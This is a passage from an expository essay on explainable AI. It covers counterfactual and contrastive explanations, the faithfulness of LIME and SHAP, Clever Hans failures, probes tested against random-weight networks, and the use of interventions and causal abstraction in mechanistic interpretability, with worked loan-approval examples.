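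Other researchers have automated the search for a frontier. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) describes a method that computes all the best trade-offs between correctness and explainability and lets the user choose among them. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes a faster search whose weaker guarantee covers only explanations close to the one found. These trade-offs resemble the game's frontier, though nothing indicates that the game inspired this work. The methods measure explainability with a formula that approximates users' preferences, whereas the game would test Alice herself.

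Nobody has yet tested any of these programs with a real person in Alice's role. Watson made up the utilities for Ruth, for Bert and Ernie, and for the defendant, and no borrowers, patients or defendants took part. An experimenter could test the complexity score without much difficulty by showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the simplified model's output for new cases, and counting their mistakes.

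## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

Most refused applicants could not supply the hypotheses and utilities that Watson and Floridi's game requires. A counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ, requires much less of them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing anything about the model, and the bank doesn't have to reveal its weights. Wachter and colleagues want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before they apply again.

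### Nearest worlds, foils and interventions

A counterfactual is about something that did not happen, so it is not obvious what could make it true. The most popular answer among philosophers, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "if this glass had dropped, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in all the closest worlds in which it drops. Lewis took the closest worlds to be those most similar to the actual one. A world in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around the falling glass doesn't count, because it differs from ours more than the drop requires.

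Similarity is hard to define because two worlds can be alike in one respect and different in another. In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment offers counterexamples to Lewis's account of which respects matter most. The same problem arises in finding the "closest" successful loan application, since applications can be alike in income but differ in address or payment history.

Other philosophers began with the question that an explanation answers. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, tells of a guest who complains about the long shadow a tower casts over his host's terrace. The host explains the shadow by the tower's height. A maid later explains the height by the shadow. She says the host wanted every sunset to darken the terrace where he had declared his love to a woman he later killed. Which fact explains the other therefore depends on the conversation.

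On the theory described in AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, three things determine which why-question someone is asking: the topic, the contrast class (the alternatives the questioner has in mind) and the relevance relation (the kind of reason the questioner wants). An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan may want to know why it didn't approve the loan, or why it didn't offer a smaller one. The applicant may want a fact from the file or the policy behind the score.

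Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. These terms reached XAI largely through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. Miller thought XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His first finding was that people ask contrastive questions ("why this outcome rather than that one?"), even when they leave the second half unsaid. He also found that people expect one or two causes rather than all of them, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes.

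Miller uses a program that sorts pictures of arthropods to show how a contrast shortens an explanation. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, because spiders have eight. If they ask why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", the answer has to mention the eyes, because flies also have six legs. Either answer can leave out everything the two animals share.

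A foil is a different outcome, such as an approval, while a counterfactual describes different circumstances, such as an income of £45,000. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, explaining why one occurred rather than the other is nearly the same as finding the counterfactual. The two tasks differ when a doctor is choosing among seven treatments.

Woodward (1997), whose what-if questions Alice had to answer in the explanation game, proposes testing such claims by intervention. An intervention changes one variable and can affect the outcome only through that variable, as a well-run experiment tries to do. This is easy with a credit model, because the developer can change one input and rerun the program.

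Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that, strictly speaking, the new input does not *cause* the new output, because a trained model is a mathematical function and only the computer running it has causes and effects. Buijsman keeps Woodward's approach but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. Running the program still shows what the output would be for a different input, as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works. The approach also extends to counterfactuals about training data. Developers of facial recognition systems found that the systems made more errors on darker skin, traced this to training sets of mainly light-skinned faces, and reduced the gap with more representative data. Altering a single input photograph would not have shown them what effect changing the training data would have.

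### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues adapt their definition from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if the person would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues change this condition to "if q were false, S would not believe p", and say that q then explains why S believes p, even if q has no bearing on whether p is true. For example, someone may trust a coworker only because the coworker is a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust although it is no evidence of honesty. In their application, they replace S with the model and the belief with the model's score.

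The method turns training round. A developer who trains a network keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts one person's data. It looks for the input *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where

- *x* is the applicant's actual input, a list of numbers such as income and years at the current address;
- *x′* is a candidate alternative to it;
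- *f* is the trained model, so *f(x′)* is the score the alternative would get;
- *y′* is the score the applicant wants, such as the threshold for approval;
- *d(x, x′)* is the distance between the actual input and the alternative;
- *λ* (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much a missed target counts compared with distance.

If *λ* is small, the optimal solution changes almost nothing and misses the target. The program therefore raises *λ* step by step until the score is close enough to *y′*. It also starts from several random points, because this kind of search can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

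The distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by a measure of how much that feature normally varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here *k* runs over the features, and MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*. For income, this is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income in the dataset. Suppose five people earn 15,000, 20,000, 25,000, 35,000 and 60,000 euros. The median is 25,000, the gaps in order of size are 0, 5,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 35,000, and the deviation is 10,000. If the richest of the five earned 6 million instead, the deviation would still be 10,000, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce solutions that alter only one or two features, which are easier to put into a sentence.

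The result is unusually easy to check. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) says that counterfactual explanations correctly identify the minimal change under a chosen distance, even though they leave the model as opaque as before. "Minimal" is a little generous, since the search can miss the nearest solution, but anybody with access to the model can enter *x′* and see whether the decision changes.

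### A lender with three inputs

Take an invented lender that approves an application when

$$2\times\text{income} + \text{years at address} - 3\times\text{missed payments} \geq 6,$$

with income in units of 10,000 euros. An applicant earns 25,000 euros, has lived at her address for 2 years and has missed 1 payment. Her score is 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, so the lender refuses. Suppose the median absolute deviations are 10,000 euros, 4 years and 1 payment. Three changes to a single feature would have got her the loan:

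| Change | New score | Distance | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros more income | 6 | 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 | Look for better-paid work |
| 2 more years at the address | 6 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | Wait |
| No missed payment | 7 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | Nothing, unless the record is wrong |

A longer time at her address is the nearest change, so a lender using the method would tell her that she would have got the loan if she had lived there for 4 years. That is true, but she can only wait, and in two years the lender may be using another model.

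In this example, if only the years change, the best solution is to add 2 − 1/(8*λ*) years. With *λ* = 1 that is 1.875 years, which gives a score of 5.875 and another refusal. A larger *λ* brings the score closer to 6 but never all the way, so the lender should round up and run the model again before sending the letter.

None of the three statements is the only correct explanation, and they can be combined in endless ways, such as 5,000 euros more and 1 more year, at a distance of 0.75. Which explanation the applicant receives depends on the distance function, which depends partly on the lender's other customers. If most of them had lived at their addresses for about the same time, the deviation for years might be 1 instead of 4. The two extra years would then be at a distance of 2, and income and the missed payment would tie for nearest at 1. The applicant would get different advice, although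 neither the applicant nor the model had changed.

One fix is to require that a counterfactual be actionable, meaning that the person could make the change. Slides by BigInsight (2021), a Norwegian research centre, list this among the desirable properties of a counterfactual, together with sparsity (few changes) and diversity (a range of options). The lender could stop the search from changing the address or past payments, which would leave income. But if the missed payment belongs to somebody else's account, that row is the most useful of the three, because it shows the applicant which record to dispute. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with their circumstances in mind. For this lender, it would be enough to send all three and say which the applicant could act on, which she could only wait for and which she should check for errors.

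A ban on explanations that cite changes nobody can make would also have hidden the most important result in Wachter and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against black students. Then they asked what changes to these inputs would have given each of five students an average predicted grade.

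Their first distance function squared the raw changes and added them up. Because earlier grades cover a much narrower range than exam scores, even a change in grades that was large for that range added little to the total, and the program proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. It also gave race, which the data coded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The researchers fixed the race values by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the nearer solution. They fixed the grades by dividing each change by the median absolute deviation, after which the program left grades unchanged.

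With both repairs in place, the three white students each got a counterfactual about the exam alone, for instance that a score of 34.0 would have given an average prediction. Both black students got one that changed the exam score and also made them white. That is direct evidence that the model treated those two students differently because of race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a white student who saw only the sentence about the exam could not conclude that race played no part, since a counterfactual reports only some of the dependencies. Counterfactual eclipse can happen this way even when nobody intends it. For finding bias across a whole population, they recommend large-scale statistics over explanations of single decisions.

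### Anticipating the user's mistake

Some psychological evidence suggests that people think counterfactually without prompting. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate by hitting it. The viewers' gaze followed the path that the second ball would have taken without the collision. Counterfactual explanations may therefore feel natural, though the experiment doesn't show that they help people make better decisions.

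Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether contrastive explanations help people learn. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible and likes indoor group activities. A simulated AI, which the researchers set to be right about 71 per cent of the time, suggested pilates for her.

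Buçinca and colleagues tried to guess what the participant was already thinking, rather than list everything in favour of pilates as a conventional explanation would. They fitted one scoring formula to the choices of an exercise scientist and another to the choices of laypeople. The AI suggested the exercise that scored highest on the expert's formula. The foil was the exercise that laypeople would most probably choose instead, which for Natalie was resistance training. A program then compared the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights, and GPT-4, a language model, turned the differences into prose. In an invented example, pilates might score 3 for flexibility and 1 for muscle, while resistance training scores 0 and 2, and the two score the same for setting. The explanation would then include resistance training's advantage for muscle, emphasise pilates' advantage for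 flexibility, and omit groups and indoor rooms.

The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant made 5 choices alone, then 14 under one of five randomly assigned conditions, then 5 more alone. The researchers measured learning by how well each person did on the last 5 choices, adjusting for how well they had done on the first 5.

| Condition during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
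|---|---|
| Contrast with the choice laypeople would probably make | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown after choosing | 43% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| One-sided explanation of the AI's choice | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

The difference between the first group and the one-sided group was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons) but small, since 8 percentage points on five questions is less than half a question. There is weaker evidence that the choice of foil matters. The predicted foil beat the random one by 6 points, which was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues think this may be because even a random exercise was a fairly sensible option for most of the characters. They expect a larger gap in medicine, where a random treatment would often be absurd, and with a program that modelled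 each user separately.

The comparison with the group that had no AI may make every kind of assistance look slightly better than it was. The researchers excluded people in the AI-assisted groups who got fewer than 20 per cent of their answers right, but they describe no such rule for the group without AI. The comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations does not have this problem, because the same rule applied to both.

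Contrastive explanations did not improve the decisions people made while using the AI. Accuracy was 56 per cent with contrastive explanations using the predicted foil and 58 per cent with one-sided explanations, which was not a significant difference, and people followed the AI's wrong suggestions equally often. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. People who made their own choice first and then read why the AI's was better felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast beforehand, although they learned about as much.

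It is unclear how far this applies to a refused applicant. The participants learned about exercise in a single session, and nobody tested them again later. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking gained more from the predicted contrast than those who scored low (52 against 42 per cent correct). Buçinca and colleagues also expect their approach to be most valuable where there are many options, because the foil is harder to guess. With a loan, the foil is nearly always approval, and the applicant needs a fact about the lender's model that learning about credit would not supply. The experiment is more relevant to the loan officer, who makes similar decisions every day and could get better at them.

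### Approvals with no borrowers behind them

A counterfactual can be true of a model even if it fits no real person. The invented lender would approve an applicant with no income, one missed payment and 9 years at the same address, because 0 + 9 − 3 = 6. If the lender has never had a borrower like that, the model still returns a score, but the lender's data give no reason to think that such a person would repay.

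Wachter and colleagues saw this problem in image recognition. Researchers who study adversarial perturbations look for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network misclassify it, and that change is often barely visible. Informally, the altered picture seems to lie just outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether *x′* is possible matters at least as much as whether it is close, and that counterfactuals will not reliably explain image classifications until researchers can describe that space better.

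For tables of personal data, they limit each variable to the range that occurs in the training data. They did this with a network that predicts diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight variables, and found, for example, that one woman's risk score would have been 0.51 with a two-hour insulin reading of 154.3. These limits aren't enough for the lender, though, because they apply to each variable separately. If some customers have no income and others have spent 9 years at one address, the limits would allow both values together even if no customer had both.

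A stricter rule, which BigInsight's slides call feasibility, accepts *x′* only from a region that contains many real cases. The applicant then hears about a successful application that resembles actual ones. However, the nearest realistic approval may be further from her application than the nearest approval of any kind, so the lender may ask her to change more than the model requires. Somebody also has to decide how many similar cases are enough. The restriction is probably worthwhile for advising applicants, but an auditor should also search without it, because the restricted search would never reveal that a model lends to people with no income.

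### Advice that fails when someone follows it

Suppose the applicant learns that earning 10,000 euros more would have got her the loan, and she takes a job in another city that pays exactly that much more. Because she has moved, her years at her current address drop to 0. Her score is 7 + 0 − 3 = 4, the same as before, so the lender refuses her again.

Philosophers had already worked out why this sort of reasoning fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Stalnaker's example of J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor, because the second statement is about a Hoover who is still American. In the same way, the lender's statement is about an applicant who earns more and stays where she is. Adding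 a condition can also make a counterfactual false. If she got the raise but missed another payment, her score would be 7 + 2 − 6 = 3.

What the lender told her was strictly true, because Wachter and colleagues' definition includes the condition that all other variables remain constant. A developer can meet that condition by entering the same numbers for the other variables, but the applicant can't change one thing in her life and keep everything else the same. The effect of changing a program's input is therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing the circumstances that the input records.

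Wachter and colleagues defend treating the variables as independent. They say that one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people look for mistakes in their data, and that a mistake in one entry need not cause a mistake in another. This is a good reply for the missed payment. They also argue that an accurate causal model of how age, weight and number of pregnancies affect one another would be very hard to build and to explain to laypeople. That is surely right, but it doesn't help an applicant who is about to move house. An easier precaution would be to let applicants enter a whole plan, including the new salary and the new address, and see the resulting score.

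Even a plan that accounts for every input may change the score without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict. Two more years at an address would get the applicant her loan, whether or not they made her more likely to repay. This advice serves her because she wants the loan. But a patient who hears that a lower insulin reading would reduce the diabetes score wants to avoid diabetes, and lowering the reading would be useless if it didn't affect the disease. Wachter and colleagues accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from a causal model.

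The lender has its own reason to worry about this. If many applicants stayed put just to improve their scores, a long stay would become weaker evidence that someone will repay, and the lender would have to retrain the model. People who had waited two years on the lender's advice could then find that the rule had changed.

### How much Lewis contributed

The method uses Lewis's vocabulary, but no step seems to depend on his theory. Engineers were already computing much the same thing. DeepFool, a program for attacking image classifiers, finds the smallest change that alters the classification, and Wachter and colleagues themselves describe this as "a counterfactual by a different name". Martens and Provost had also searched for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult content.

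Wachter and colleagues say their approach is more like Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than Lewis's "miracles." Pearl, a computer scientist, changes one variable in a system of equations and recalculates, whereas Lewis imagines a small breach of the laws of nature that lets the alternative come about. Wachter and colleagues also note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds, and they take their own measure from statistics.

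Lewis's theory may also add little here, because he needed closeness to deal with an ordinary "if", which leaves most things open. "If the glass had dropped" does not settle who dropped it or onto what, so something has to pick out the relevant cases. A completed loan application gives the model every input it needs, so there is only one case to run, and its score determines whether the counterfactual is true without any comparison of worlds. Distance matters only for deciding which of the many true counterfactuals to tell the applicant.

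Lewis and Stalnaker's work on invalid inferences is more plausibly useful. A lender could have learned from it that "you would have been approved with a higher salary" does not imply approval for every way of getting a higher salary. But Wachter and colleagues' method makes no use of this point.

The theory of contrastive questions has had a clearer effect than the theory of possible worlds. Someone could delete every mention of possible worlds from Wachter and colleagues' paper and still write the same program. Buçinca and colleagues, however, cite Lipton and Miller for the idea that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), and they built a component to predict the foil because of this idea. Without the foil, their system would produce the one-sided explanations that they used for comparison, and people who read those learned less.

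## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A lender can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed application and seeing whether the decision changes. Other explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP, are harder to check. These methods give each input a weight for its contribution to the output, and no single rerun of the model could confirm or refute that weight. Both are post-hoc methods, in which a separate program explains the trained model without changing it. The explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes.

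### How LIME and SHAP assign weights

LIME makes many altered copies of the application it has to explain, changing the income in one and the debt in another. The model scores each copy. LIME then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, counting copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones. The weights in this sum are the explanation. A large negative weight on debt means that, among similar applications, more debt goes with a lower score.

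The range of similar cases used to explain a decision can reverse the explanation. In an invented example, a model gives otherwise identical applicants 40, 60, 50, 40 and 60 points for having one, two, three, four and five credit accounts. The applicant has three. A straight line through the scores for two, three and four accounts falls by 10 points per account, but the best-fitting line through all five scores rises by 2 points per account. The applicant would hear that more accounts hurt if the explanation used the narrow range, but that they help if it used the wide one, although the model and the application are the same.

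SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the facts about the applicant. Suppose the average is 60, and an applicant with a low income and one missed payment scores 20. If SHAP fixes only the low income and fills in the payment history from other applicants, the score averages 50. If it fixes only the missed payment and fills in the income, the score averages 40. Each fact's contribution depends on which one SHAP adds first, so SHAP averages the contributions over both orders.

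| Order | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 − 60 = −10 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Missed payment first | 20 − 40 = −20 | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| Average | −15 | −25 |

The two averages add up to −40, the whole difference. However, filling in the gaps from other people's records treats the inputs as independent, which can create records of people who could not exist. For example, a medical model with inputs for sex and pregnancy may be given records of pregnant men to score.

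### The horses with a watermark

Explanations of this general kind have exposed real faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark in the lower left corner. The classifier relied on the watermark and failed when the researchers removed it. They named the effect after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its master.

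Other researchers found the same fault in different networks. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector meant to pick out horses as unusual among ordinary pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted the watermark. The detector also evidently relied on bars and fences, because many of the photographs showed horses jumping or standing in enclosures. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a method that gives each part of a picture a range of relevance scores instead of one. The watermark scored high even near the bottom of its range.

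The heatmap suggested that the classifier relied on the watermark but could not establish this on its own, and removing the watermark provided a test. A heatmap centred on the horse would have needed testing just as much, though fewer people would have thought to do it.

### Explanations that are false on purpose

A weighted sum is simpler than a neural network, so it has to be wrong about the network somewhere. If the two always agreed, the lender could use the sum instead of the network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees when a model that people can understand predicts about as well as the black box, which recent results suggest is often the case for tabular data. That would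 include many credit models. Where the simpler model predicts worse, Räz points out, choosing it also sacrifices some truth, because it captures less about the world.

The philosopher Will Fleisher has defended LIME by comparing it with scientific models that contain idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles never interact, yet it helps people understand why a balloon swells as it rises. Fleisher argues that LIME can likewise help people understand a network by simplifying it, showing which inputs made a difference and focusing on one pattern of cause and effect.

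Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood is not in itself the problem, but asks whether LIME and SHAP succeed as idealisations. Some idealisations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution as if deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms spread much further. The 5-kilometre limit saved computation but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature, where physicists can add terms for the interactions between particles and see that the answer hardly changes.

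Sullivan turns this into tests for explanation methods. One test requires the explanation's simple model to give the same output as the original for every input. LIME and SHAP fail this test. In one comparison of methods, even the best agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Another test removes the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done this for LIME or SHAP. A lender could try it on a single refusal. If the explanation mentions only income and missed payments, altering the address and the length of employment should not change the decision. But a credit model needs a value for every input, so the lender would have to substitute another address instead of removing it, and the result may depend on which one.

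An explanation that passed such a check could still mislead its audience. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and have other equations for that case, but many users of XAI don't know how machine learning works, let alone where an approximation to it fails. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly argues that approximate models help experts make predictions within a limited range but can mislead a layperson who takes them for an account of how the system functions. Räz thinks idealisations should at least be labelled as such, and he warns that later work often drops the labels.

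Fleisher's comparison therefore answers the objection that a simplified explanation can never give understanding, but it does not show that any particular explanation does. A lender who relies on this comparison should state the explanation's limits, as physicists do, for example by telling the applicant how often the simple model agreed with the real one on similar applications.

### True of the model, false of the world

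Scientists who use these methods often hope to learn about nature from the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even an accurate model with a faithful explanation cannot, without further evidence, show how a natural phenomenon works. The paper supports this with three cases, each using a better model than the last.

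The least successful model comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heatmaps showed that the networks used the edges of the image and the letters marking the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed that the letters mattered by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the networks could use the letters to predict the diagnosis. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps were faithful to the networks, but they marked the letters in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs, so people needed knowledge of radiology to see that only the patches were related to disease.

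In the next case, the misleading clue works at every hospital. If sick patients always lay differently on the table, a network that used posture and one that used the lungs would make the same predictions, and adding more hospitals would never distinguish them. Testing a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would, but someone would have to know enough to arrange the test. In the final case, a model is right about every possible input. Two such models could still reach the same answers by different steps, and faithful explanations would describe both correctly without showing which one worked as nature does.

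Oh and Jin still see a use for explaining models, because an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from theory or experiment. The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) take a similar view in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, noting that connecting a model's behaviour to physical causes requires information from outside the model.

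Watson had earlier traced a dispute among statisticians to the same confusion. They disagreed about whether SHAP should ever test a model on combinations of inputs that no real person could have. Watson argues that the answer depends on the question being asked. An auditor who suspects discrimination wants to know how the model uses race, and can reasonably use unrealistic combinations to find out. A doctor who hopes to learn what causes a disease needs a method that accounts for how the inputs vary together in real patients.

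### Tests that a false explanation would fail

Watson also proposes a general standard for trusting an explanation, which he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In Mayo's error statistics, a claim earns support by passing a *severe* test, one that it would probably have failed if it had been false. The test has to satisfy two conditions:

1. The result agrees with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the result would have disagreed with it with high probability.

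Suppose an auditor tests the claim that a credit model ignores postcodes by changing the postcode in 10 randomly chosen applications, and no decision changes. If postcodes affected 1 decision in 100, the auditor would still have seen no change with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, so the result is hardly evidence for the claim. With 300 applications, the chance of missing such an effect drops to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Seeing no change would then be fairly good evidence against an effect of that size or larger, though a smaller one could still go undetected.

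Watson finds that most explanation methods fall well short of this standard. A credit model has a record of its performance on test data, but LIME and SHAP ordinarily produce weights without any error rate. Running them many times would show how much the weights vary by chance, but not whether a straight line was a sensible description. Watson therefore also recommends examining how the weights change as the neighbourhood grows, which would have exposed the problem with the five credit accounts. He regards Anchors as an improvement because it looks for rules that hold with at least a stated probability near the case in question. A user can check this by drawing new cases.

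Some limits remain no matter how carefully people test. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method of assigning weights can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. Two small models, each with income as its only input, show part of the difficulty. In both, low, middle and high incomes are equally common.

| Model | Low | Middle | High | Average | SHAP value for a middle income |
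|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |

SHAP must give income a value of +1 in both models, because its values have to add up to the difference from the average. But a higher income would raise the applicant's score in model A and sharply lower it in model B. The value of +1 is correct, but the applicant cannot use it to decide whether to look for better-paid work. Rerunning the model with a higher income would show whether that would help. People can also deliberately make explanation methods give misleading results, which is another reason to check those results against the model itself.

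### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

One severe test of an explanation method is to run it on a system that has nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from research on neural networks. In one, heatmaps still looked plausible after researchers had replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

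The paper's own experiments concern probes, another name for diagnostic classifiers. If a probe can tell from a network's internal activity whether a film review is favourable, researchers may conclude that the network has worked out the sentiment. The proposed test compares the trained network with copies of the same design that have random weights. With *B* random copies, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{B+1}$$

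If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 20 match it, *p* is 21/101, or about 0.21, and the finding deserves little confidence.

The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model, with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. In an experiment on another small model, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's representations of the words accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. By the last layers, the trained model held significantly more geographical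 information than the random copies.

Random networks do so well because the words themselves carry much of the information. A review that contains "dreadful" is probably unfavourable, and random layers scramble the word without destroying it. Comparing the results with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in its input. Comparing them with results from random copies corrects for this with little extra work, and it would be reasonable to expect this test of anyone who reports a discovery inside a network. Even when a finding passes, the probe may have found information that the network contains but never uses.

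### Looking for the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability tries to get past such correlations by finding a network's parts and what they do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They trace it to the philosophy of mechanisms, in which William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. A biologist explaining the heart this way would name its chambers and valves, describe what each does, and show how their arrangement moves blood around the body.

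The corresponding parts of a network are features, such as a detector for curves in a vision model. Features connected by weights form a circuit, the smallest piece of the network that can carry out a given task. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly look for features in patterns of activity across many neurons.

Researchers can test an explanation using interventionism, the approach of Woodward and Pearl. Instead of only observing that a component is active when the network recognises a car, they switch it off or change its activity and see what happens to the output. Philosophy's influence is clearer in the finished theory than in the field's history, and an engineer could have thought of switching components off without reading the philosophy of mechanisms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums,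 and that Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, compared it to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

Even interventions can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example, which can be recast as a credit check. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the answer to "Is there a missed payment?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One research team switches off B, finds that the network still works, and reports that A is the circuit. Another switches off A and reports that B is. Both reports pass the usual test, and neither circuit could be smaller.

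Philosophers call this overdetermination, as when two assassins fire at once and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Here, a different intervention shows that the network uses both A and B. If there is no missed payment and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which could not happen if B were the whole circuit. The same experiment on B shows that A is not the whole circuit either. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some circumstances, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would reveal it. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

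### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives a more exact meaning to the claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm, match each of its variables to part of the network's activity, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activity.

Take a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds *a* and *b*, stores the result, and then adds *c*. Researchers think they have found the activity that stores *a* + *b*, and test it as follows:

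1. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. They run it on 4, 5 and 9 and record the activity in question, which should now stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. They run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace that activity with the recorded activity.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

If the activity stored *b* + *c* instead, the output would be 1 + 14 = 15. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the proportion of correct predictions, known as interchange-intervention accuracy. A high score looks like strong evidence for the hypothesis, because a wrong one seems very likely to fail.

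Whether it would fail depends on how freely researchers may match variables to activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the matching can be any function, because almost any network then counts as carrying out almost any algorithm. Suppose a network merely keeps *a*, *b* and *c* side by side. A sufficiently complicated matching function could add *a* and *b* itself, making the sum appear to be present in the network. To "set" the sum to 9, it could select any internal state that makes the network output 12. The test would succeed even though the matching function, not the network, had computed the sum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

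Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only simple matchings, typically linear ones, which read a variable off a direction in the network's activity. This makes the test severe again, provided that networks store information in this form. A linear test will miss anything a network stores in a more complicated way.

### Whether philosophy changed a result

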